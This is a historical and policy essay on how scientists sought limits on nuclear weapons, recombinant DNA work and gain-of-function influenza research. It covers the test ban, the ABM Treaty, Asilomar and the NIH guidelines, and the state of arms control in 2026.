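The timing suggests that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war, led to the partial test ban. The Americans and British had offered such a ban two months before the crisis, and Khrushchev had turned it down. In July 1963 he accepted almost the same terms. By then he and Kennedy wanted to show that they could control the arms race, and both their countries had just finished large series of tests. Khrushchev had also quarrelled openly with China, which was still working on its first bomb and opposed the treaty, so he had less reason to avoid offending its leaders. Pugwash scientists had been making their case since 1957, so their campaign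 is a poor explanation for his change of mind in 1963.

### Andrei Sakharov

Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, put his case directly to Soviet leaders while he worked at a secret weapons laboratory. He took no part in the Pugwash conferences during those years. The details come mostly from his memoirs.

Sakharov joined the programme in 1948 and believed the world would be safer if both sides had the bomb. In November 1955 a test of his most advanced design killed a soldier and a small girl. At the banquet afterwards he proposed a toast, hoping that such bombs would explode only over test sites and never over cities. The marshal in charge replied with a crude joke implying that scientists should make the weapons and leave their use to others.

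Sakharov then estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually cause about 10,000 deaths, mostly through tiny doses of radiation spread over the whole world and thousands of years. On that basis, the tests up to 1957 would kill about half a million people. His estimate assumed that no dose of radiation is entirely safe, which scientists still debate. When he published the work in 1958, it suited Soviet propaganda because it undercut American talk of a "clean" bomb.

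Arguing against Soviet tests was much harder. In 1958 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the atomic programme, took Sakharov's objections to Khrushchev, who dismissed them. In July 1961 Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note warning that new tests would wreck the talks. Khrushchev answered in front of a roomful of scientists and officials that Sakharov should leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work on a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested that October. In September 1962 he tried to stop a test that he thought needlessly duplicated another. He failed, put his head down on his desk and wept.

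Sakharov's most useful intervention came that same year, after a colleague, Viktor Adamsky, reminded him that Eisenhower had once suggested a ban that left out underground tests. Sakharov took the idea to the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, who passed it to the leadership and later told him they were interested. Sakharov was proud of this, but Khrushchev had already heard the proposal from the Americans. Sakharov could add a leading Soviet bomb designer's assurance that the programme could continue under such a ban. That may have helped, but the Cuban missile crisis followed so soon that nobody can separate its effect from his.

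Sakharov kept his clearance for another five years. In 1967 he wrote to the leadership in favour of an American proposal to limit missile defences, and asked permission to argue for it in the press. The authorities refused. In 1968 he wrote a long essay on peace and intellectual freedom, which circulated in typescript and reached *The New York Times* that July. The government then barred him from secret work. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 and spent nearly seven years in internal exile after criticising the invasion of Afghanistan. He felt personally responsible for deaths from testing and acted on that feeling while he still had access to the leadership, though he did not think he had been wrong to build the bomb.

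### Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

There is a stronger case that scientists helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The treaty barred each superpower from defending its whole territory against nuclear missiles. Each could have two small systems, and after 1974 only one.

The case for limiting missile defences was not obvious. If one country builds defences, its rival's cheapest response is to build enough extra missiles to overwhelm them, so defences intensify the arms race. They also make a crisis more dangerous by giving each side a reason to strike first, because defences that could never stop a full attack might stop the few missiles the other side has left after a surprise strike.

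American strategists and scientists worked this out around 1960, some of them in a joint Harvard–MIT seminar that included Henry Kissinger and the economist Thomas Schelling. In a 1992 study, the political scientist Emanuel Adler treated them as an epistemic community, a network of experts that governments consult when they are uncertain. He argued that their theories first became American policy, then spread to the Soviet Union, and finally shaped the ABM Treaty. Remorse had little to do with these theories. A few members had worked on the bomb, but the group wanted to make deterrence stable by preserving each side's ability to destroy the other. Japanese Pugwash scientists, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, objected to this.

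Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is the fullest account of how the argument might have reached Moscow. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022) tests each step of that account. The evidence for the first step is strong. In January 1964, at a Pugwash conference in India, two American physicists presented the case against missile defence. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, was deeply sceptical. By the end of the year, after more informal meetings with Americans, he had become more sympathetic, according to two of the Americans he met. Much of this persuasion took place in smaller gatherings, including a study group that the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led from 1962 to 1975. Kubbig's *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996) credits Pugwash and Doty's group with a "radical change" in Moscow's position.

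The second link, from Soviet scientists to Soviet leaders, is much weaker. Evangelista argues that senior Soviet scientists had privileged access in Moscow, while their American counterparts had to compete with other groups for attention. Officials watched the discussions and came to one meeting of Doty's group in December 1967. But there is very little direct evidence that scientists pressed the leadership to limit missile defences. Evangelista, who had worked in the Soviet archives, said in an interview recorded in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* that they held less than one might hope.

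The best evidence in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) is a report that Millionshchikov drafted for the Academy of Sciences in September 1972. He claimed that governments had used several Pugwash proposals in treaties, and he listed six agreements, including the test ban and the ABM Treaty. But he was trying to justify continued state support for the Soviet Pugwash group, as Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) explain in *Article Review Forum No. 852*. The report shows that he thought his superiors would find the claim plausible, which is some evidence of Pugwash's influence, but any organisation asking for money would write much the same.

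Soviet leaders also heard the argument from American officials. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who replied angrily that defense was moral and attack immoral. So three years after Millionshchikov began to change his mind, Kosygin either had not heard the argument before or had not accepted it. Official talks began in 1969 and gave the Americans many more chances to explain it.

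Cost and politics also gave both governments reasons to accept limits. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in nuclear forces, so it could accept limits without locking itself into an inferior position. Khrushchev had already complained in 1960 that "missiles are not cucumbers, one cannot eat them". In the United States, people living near proposed anti-ballistic missile (ABM) sites protested, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking the system. President Nixon therefore had good reason to trade it away while he could still get something for it.

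The hardest question is whether Soviet leaders still believed that missile defence could work. If their engineers had already given up on it, the leaders gave up almost nothing by signing the ABM Treaty, and they would probably have signed without hearing from any scientist about strategic stability. If the leaders were still hopeful, they needed a reason to stop, and the scientists' argument was the best available. The 2022 case study rates the two possibilities as about equally likely. That seems fair, and it makes Pugwash a plausible but unproven cause of the treaty. The case is also weak evidence of what such meetings usually achieve, because it was picked as the most promising example.

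### Theodore Taylor and the theft of nuclear material

Theodore Taylor had a narrower aim than Sakharov or Pugwash, and got more enforceable results. At Los Alamos between 1949 and 1956, he designed some of the smallest American atomic bombs, as well as the most powerful one ever tested that used no fusion. He loved the work, but in the early 1970s he told the writer John McPhee, "I wish I hadn't done it. The whole thing was wrong." This is closer to guilty regret than anything Oppenheimer or Sakharov is known to have said about building the bomb.

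Taylor's skill at making bombs small and simple led him to worry that a few people, perhaps even one, could build a crude bomb from published information if they could steal enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Private companies were handling more of both as nuclear power grew, and the Atomic Energy Commission had relied largely on the materials' high price to make the companies look after them. From the mid-1960s Taylor raised the danger with officials in Washington and at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, but he made little progress and then went public. McPhee's profile of him ran in *The New Yorker* in December 1973 and became a book, *The Curve of Binding Energy*. In 1974 Taylor and the lawyer Mason Willrich published *Nuclear Theft: Risks and Safeguards*.

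The rules did get much stricter. In 1974 Congress passed a law to replace the commission and gave the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an office responsible for safeguarding nuclear material. By the end of the decade, companies holding enough material for a bomb had to be able to defend it against a well-armed group with help from an insider. A convention opened for signature in 1980 also required governments that joined it to protect nuclear material in international transport.

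Taylor was one of several causes. In 1965 a plant in Pennsylvania could not account for roughly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and in 1967 an official panel advised the commission to plan for theft by terrorists or criminals. The attack on the Munich Olympics in 1972 made such theft seem less far-fetched. The commission tightened its rules in November 1973, a month before McPhee's articles came out. In 1974 its own consultants found even the new rules inadequate, and a senator published their report a few weeks before India tested a bomb.

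Stricter rules would probably have come without Taylor, but perhaps later and in a weaker form. He made the danger concrete, and his record made it hard for officials to claim that he didn't understand bombs. The American rules also pass all four tests of a durable safeguard: they are written regulations, inspectors enforce them, they have survived every change of president since the 1970s, and they bind companies whose managers have never designed a weapon. However, Taylor was asking for something much easier to achieve than a treaty, because guarding plutonium threatened no country's security and one government could order it.

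### Arms control in December 2026

The treaties limiting the superpowers' weapons have lasted less well:

| Agreement | What it limits | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | In force, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
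| ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile defences | Ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | Ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | All nuclear explosions | Never entered into force |
| New START (2010) | American and Russian long-range nuclear forces | Expired in February 2026 |

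New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, before the treaty expired. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow offered to keep the main limits for a time after expiry, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August.

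On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals. It also notes, as a hopeful sign, that Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts before it would negotiate. China's arsenal is still far smaller than theirs. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, and the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each.

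The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, outliving both its signers and the Soviet Union. But it allowed either side to leave on six months' notice, and President George W. Bush withdrew once he decided that the United States wanted missile defences. The treaty therefore bound a government that never shared the scientists' reasoning only for as long as that government chose to stay. The partial test ban also allows withdrawal. It has probably survived because the nuclear powers have found it easy to obey, since they could test underground and later learned to do without full-scale tests.

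The halt to underground testing is less secure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says the 1996 treaty bars all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. About 179 countries have ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but it can't take effect until several holdouts do, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Governments have mostly chosen not to test. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in 1992 and China in 1996, and North Korea, the only country to test this century, has not tested since 2017.

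In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that it was unclear whether he meant explosions or only missile launches. His administration has since accused China of testing in secret. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives, meant to make such hidden tests easier to detect. The treaty's inspectors could in principle check the accusation on site, but they have no right to do so until the treaty enters into force. In November about 250 experts were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026).

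## Did the pause on recombinant DNA lead to rules that lasted?

The pause did largely lead to lasting rules. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain gene-splicing experiments. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued safety rules that laboratories still follow, in much looser form. The biologists acted before the work had hurt anyone. They also had an advantage over the atomic scientists, because many of the people they wanted to restrain depended on NIH grants. Most of the hazards they feared turned out not to exist, and some of the biologists came to regret the warning rather than the technology.

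Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. Researchers join the pieces in a test tube and usually put the result into bacteria, which copy it each time they divide.

### From one experiment to a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals. In the summer of 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher there, phoned Berg and urged him not to go ahead, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that Pollack feared for laboratory workers if tumour genes got into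 such a common bacterium. Berg was indignant but dropped that part of the plan, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). He instead put bacterial genes into SV40 DNA, and in 1972 he reported the first man-made DNA hybrid.

Berg's method was slow and difficult. In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, found a much simpler one, which Berg said "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Researchers began phoning Berg for materials, sometimes for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". He found they had not thought about the dangers at all.

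That summer, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to raise the matter with the National Academy of Sciences. In their letter, quoted in Sundaram's *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (2023), they conceded that "no hazard has yet been established" but called for a serious study. The Academy set up an eleven-member committee under Berg that included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure.

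In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where the strain did not already have these traits. The second would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Most gene splicing fell outside the moratorium. The group asked only for careful thought about experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

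The committee admitted that it was worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Even so, Berg recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Sundaram says they did so as far as anyone can know, a fair caution because nobody inspected the laboratories. Szilard's 1939 secrecy pact had failed when one leading laboratory refused to join. This time none openly refused, and the request was easier to accept because it covered a few kinds of experiment for a matter of months.

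### The Asilomar conference

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the moratorium. Most were molecular biologists, and more than a tenth were journalists. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to lift the moratorium with or without guidelines. He complained that nobody could measure the risks, and the discussion stalled.

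On the last evening, a few lawyers told the scientists they could be personally liable if an accident hurt someone. "They put the fear of God into the audience", Berg recalled. The organisers worked on a draft late into the night, and nearly everyone accepted it the next morning. Fear of lawsuits helped bring about the agreement, which popular accounts credit to conscience.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recommended in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that most of the work go ahead under precautions matched to the estimated risk, with four levels from minimal to high. They still wanted scientists to defer some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes. They wrote that precautions should be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved.

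The scientists' most original proposal was biological containment. Besides using air filters and sealed rooms to keep bacteria in, researchers would work with bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab.

### How the NIH guidelines worked

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the conference ended, and NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* compares P1 to an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some procedures. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inward through the whole room, and in P4 scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

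Biological containment had three levels. EK1 required *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that rarely settles in the human gut, and carriers that seldom pass their DNA to other bacteria. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacteria or the carriers further, for instance by making the bacteria depend on nutrients scarce in nature. They then had to show in laboratory tests that no more than about one in a hundred million bacteria could maintain the inserted DNA outside special conditions. EK3 required the same result from tests in animals.

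Each experiment needed a set level of both physical and biological containment, so that one barrier would still work if the other failed. If EK2 bacteria escaped from the lab, almost none of them would survive to pass on the foreign DNA.

Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, gives the requirements for work with bird DNA, which show how the grades worked. Suppose a researcher wants to isolate one chicken gene. The usual first step was a "shotgun" experiment, in which the researcher cut up all the bird's DNA and put the random fragments into bacteria. Nobody knew what those fragments contained, and some might include a dormant virus, so the rules were fairly strict. They eased as the researcher learned more:

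| Experiment with bird DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Random fragments of all the bird's DNA | P3 | EK2 |
| One fragment, at least 99% pure and free of harmful genes before joining | P2, or P3 | EK2 with P2, or EK1 with P3 |
| Bacteria from the shotgun experiment, after thorough tests find no harmful genes | P2 | EK1 |

The same shotgun experiment with DNA from an adult monkey needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because a primate virus is more likely to infect people. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do the work. The guidelines also banned splicing DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, such as smallpox virus, splicing the genes for the most powerful toxins, and deliberately releasing any organism containing recombinant DNA.

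NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants. Applicants had to estimate the hazard and state their precautions. A committee at their institution certified that the facilities were suitable, and the experts who reviewed the application for scientific merit also checked the safety plan. The national committee settled disputes and advised on changes to the rules. Other federal agencies soon adopted the guidelines for their own grantees, but private companies could ignore them.

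Researchers who broke the rules risked losing federal money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. He lost several federal grants as a result.

### Why NIH loosened the rules

The people who wrote the 1976 guidelines made them strict because they knew so little, and they expected to relax them later. Evidence soon supported doing so. Roy Curtiss, whose laboratory had built the first EK2 strain, had been one of the more cautious members of the NIH committee, but in the spring of 1977 he told NIH that he had come to think ordinary experiments with *E. coli* K-12 posed no danger to people. That June, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a pathogen.

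NIH also paid for experiments to measure the risks. In the best known, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into weakened *E. coli*. They chose polyoma because it infects mice so readily that even a small amount of working virus would cause a detectable infection. Mice that swallowed live bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not become infected. Some forms of the spliced DNA did infect mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. Putting a virus's genes into K-12 therefore seemed to make them less dangerous, the opposite of what Pollack had feared.

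*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how NIH relaxed the rules in steps. In December 1978, NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. In January 1980, it lowered them again for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies, and in 1981 it exempted most K-12 work.

In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright challenged the scientific case for relaxing the rules. She argued that the agreement at Falmouth was narrower than its publicists claimed. Participants agreed that K-12 was very unlikely to start an epidemic, but they did not settle whether it could harm the person handling it. She thought commercial and political pressure also drove the relaxation.

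Wright was probably right that scientists oversold Falmouth, but later experience supports the decision. By 2004 Berg could cite hundreds of millions of experiments without one documented hazard to public health. That record is strong evidence that routine cloning is safe, but much weaker evidence about the experiments the rules had banned or confined to P4 labs. We can conclude little from it about later influenza research that aimed to make a virus spread more easily.

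The guidelines nearly stopped being compulsory. In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning them into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group of the national committee objected. In February 1982 the full committee voted 17 to 3 for a rival plan that simplified the rules but kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Johnson and Talbot, both writing within about two years of the event, show that the guidelines remained compulsory, although Distillations says they became nonmandatory in 1981.

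### Regret over the alarm

Watson regretted warning anyone. He called the moratorium "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of", and himself a "jackass" for signing the letter. In 1977 he wrote that the affair was "hopelessly overblown". His regret is closer to guilty regret than to hindsight regret, since he thought the signatories should have known better at the time.

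At the height of the controversy, Berg had doubts about having spoken out. In a television interview in March 1977, he said that speaking out had been right "in that time and place" but that he did not know what he would do if he faced the choice again. He told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". In February 1978 he drafted a new public letter, which said that more than 250 studies had found no sign of harm and that he and his colleagues had changed their assessment. He never published it, because the push for legislation was already fading.

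Later he defended the warning while accepting that its premise was wrong. In a 2001 interview quoted in Tirrell's *With AI warning, Nobel winner joins ranks of laureates who've cautioned*, he said the hazards "which we really believed were possible, in fact, didn't exist". But raising them openly had won the scientists public admiration and the freedom to deal with the risks themselves. In 2004 he wrote that the public trusted them because they had spoken up despite having every incentive to keep quiet. Near the end of his life he said more bluntly, "We bungled things. But we built some sort of edifice."

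Berg's argument is the stronger one. A precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be imaginary, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns. In 1974 nobody had good evidence about how bacteria carrying spliced DNA would behave in the gut or the soil, and the moratorium delayed a narrow set of experiments for about seven months.

Watson has a stronger case against the rules that followed, which hindered research much more than the pause did. In 1978 a Harvard team under Walter Gilbert had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because the rules required P4, the highest level of containment. The experiment failed when rat DNA contaminated it. Still, NIH had begun to relax the rules by the end of that year, so the damage was limited.

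### Did Asilomar leave out the important questions?

Critics have complained since 1975 that the scientists discussed only laboratory safety. According to Inf'OGM (2025), a French campaign site, the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer objected that year that Asilomar had ignored the social and ethical implications of the work, including the eventual genetic engineering of humans. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, wrote that the organisers had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". They kept biological weapons and gene therapy off the agenda. Sheldon Krimsky made a similar case in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), arguing that limiting the discussion to safety also decided who counted as an expert. A biologist's opinion matters more than a bus driver's on whether a bacterium can escape, but not obviously on whether anyone should redesign living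 things.

Berg replied that these possibilities were far off, and that a three-day meeting had to deal with the experiments people were about to do. This is a good answer for gene therapy. The first federally approved trial began in 1990, and by then NIH's advisory committee, which had grown out of the 1974 letter, was reviewing such trials in public. The committee's original members were all scientists, but from 1978 at least six of its 25 members had to come from fields such as law, ethics and public health.

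Berg's answer is less convincing for weapons, because the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme while the conference met. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered banning the use of recombinant DNA to make biological weapons, but decided that the international convention of 1972 already covered this. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet programme was violating it. A ban in the guidelines would have made little difference to the Soviet programme, but it would have given American scientists a clear rule against taking part in such work.

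A second accusation is that the scientists regulated themselves to keep Congress from doing it. They had reason to worry, since members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories, and a House proposal carried prison terms and fines of up to $50,000. Berg told Congress that laws governing scientific inquiry would "stultify" creativity. No bill reached the floor of either chamber, and Kennedy dropped his after scientists opposed it.

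Berg acknowledged that the participants had a stake in not leaving the rules to others, and he listed the avoidance of "restrictive national legislation" among the benefits of Asilomar. Some participants also stood to gain financially. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

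A wish to avoid regulation does not explain the 1974 letter very well. Few politicians had heard of recombinant DNA before Berg and his colleagues publicised its dangers, and silence would have been a safer way to keep Congress out, at least for a while. Self-interest explains much better why the scientists lobbied after 1976 against bills that their warning had prompted.

Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, give some idea of what outsiders would have decided. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a board of residents to study them. Its members included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker, a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and Krimsky. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council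 wrote these recommendations into law in February 1977. The residents' rules were therefore close to the scientists' own, but the residents were judging a safety question that the scientists had already framed.

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, accepts that self-regulation won scientists their autonomy in the short run, but argues that it has bred distrust since. This contradicts Berg's claim that openness won the public's trust, though both may be right about different periods. Asilomar is hard to blame for much of the later distrust, since disputes over genetically modified food also involved corporate power and farming, which no safety conference could have settled. Berg himself thought the Asilomar model would fail on questions such as embryo research, where people disagree about values. Asilomar reached agreement partly because it left such questions out.

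### What survives in 2026

The NIH guidelines pass all four tests of a durable safeguard, though with a large gap in the fourth. They are written down, and NIH can suspend or withdraw funding from those who break them. They have outlived Berg, who died in 2023, and have continued under every president since Gerald Ford. They also bind scientists who think the original fears were silly. An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines in all its research of that kind, including privately funded projects.

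The guidelines have never bound a company unless it took federal money. From 1980 companies could register voluntarily, and 51 had registered their safety committees by 1983. Some cities and states made the rules compulsory for everyone, and federal agencies later regulated many of the industry's products under older laws. Britain covered industry much earlier, with regulations in 1978 that required companies as well as universities to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA work.

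The local committees have lasted better than the national one. NIH proposed abolishing the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). The committee survived with less power, and in 2019 NIH ended its review of individual gene-therapy trials, saying that other bodies already oversaw them. The committee then became a general advisory panel on new technologies, under a different name. The local committees still review experiments, and since June 2025 NIH has published the names of their members, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

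NIH has also kept adding to the guidelines. In 2024 it set containment rules for research on gene drives, genetic changes designed to pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring (NIH, 2024). A few escaped insects could spread a gene drive through a wild population, so the old concern with containment still applies.

NIH (2025) began an overhaul of its biosafety rules in September 2025, and on 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy that would replace the guidelines entirely. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* set 19 October as the deadline for public comments. The draft covers "research involving biohazards", whereas the present rules apply only when a researcher uses recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so a laboratory growing a dangerous natural virus can fall outside them. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, says the draft would also sort experiments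 into review categories by risk and add requirements for reporting accidents. The existing guidelines stay in force until NIH adopts a final version. The new policy would keep the 1976 rules' use of risk grades and the funder's power to enforce them.

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers put biological weapons on the agenda this time, along with artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement that disputed the meeting's democratic legitimacy and opposed self-regulation by scientists. One participant complained afterwards that most attendees worked in biotechnology.

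Participants at the anniversary meeting drafted separate appeals, which they called "entreaties", instead of a single set of recommendations. The organisers published those that at least 30 participants agreed to sign, as Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* explains. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* puts the total at 27. This approach allowed for disagreement, which the 1975 organisers had spent a night trying to overcome, but it left governments without an agreed proposal to adopt. The entreaties are not binding, whereas in 1975 NIH had a committee ready to start writing rules the day after the meeting.

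## What happened when gain-of-function researchers defended their work?

Gain-of-function researchers mostly kept the freedom to do their work until 2025, when the American government began cutting off its funding. Gain-of-function research means experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous. It is a kind of dual-use research, done for a good purpose but with results that could also be used to cause harm. Paul Berg and his colleagues had warned about the risks of their own field, but the scientists who ran the most disputed influenza experiments defended their work. The pressure for limits came from other scientists, security advisers and politicians, though both sides cited Asilomar as their model.

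### The two influenza papers of 2011

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. By 2011 it had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, though the true death rate is probably lower because mild cases go uncounted. That September, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a similar result. NIH had helped fund both projects.

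Some of Fouchier's remarks sounded like a confession. According to Scientific American, he told the Malta meeting that someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid". He told the journal *Science* that the result was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". But he wanted to publish everything. Some virologists doubted that H5N1 could ever spread between people, and he thought his work showed that it could. He also thought the work would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

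The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board had never asked for such a cut before, and it had no power to impose one. The journals, *Science* and *Nature*, agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, but the officials never found a workable one.

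On 30 March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made clearer that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested, and board members had heard new evidence about the research's benefits. The day before, the government had also issued its first policy for screening dual-use research. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that NIH had arranged the meeting to favour publication. Both papers were published by the end of June.

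The board had new evidence, which is a good reason to change a vote, so we can't conclude from the reversal that it gave in. The case also shows that publication is a poor time to impose a limit, because by then the virus existed, other scientists knew the main result, and the only choice left was how much to print.

The Dutch government had more legal power than the American board. It told Fouchier he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*. He threatened to publish without one, then applied under protest and got it within days. He challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 without clearly deciding the principle.

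### Two pauses with different purposes

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments on making H5N1 more transmissible. They maintained that the work was safe and important, and wanted time to explain it while governments reviewed their rules. Berg's group, by contrast, had called its 1974 moratorium because it did not know whether its work was safe. The influenza pause lasted about a year. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over for laboratories in countries that had settled their rules, while American-funded laboratories waited another month for new funding criteria.

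Accidents at government laboratories reopened the argument in 2014. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus on the NIH campus, and the CDC disclosed that it had accidentally sent H5N1 to another laboratory in a sample of milder flu. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made it harder to argue that the best American laboratories avoided elementary mistakes.

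That July a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group called on researchers to stop creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had made a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. More than 200 people eventually signed its statement. A rival group, Scientists for Science, answered that researchers could handle dangerous pathogens safely and that existing rules were adequate. In October the Obama White House sided partly with the critics by stopping new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and by asking scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

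### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

Published estimates of the risk differ enormously. In December 2014 Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and a founder of the Cambridge Working Group, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, published a calculation in the journal *mBio*. They estimated from American records that a high-containment laboratory would have about two accidental infections in every 1,000 years of work. They put the chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory about a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a global outbreak.

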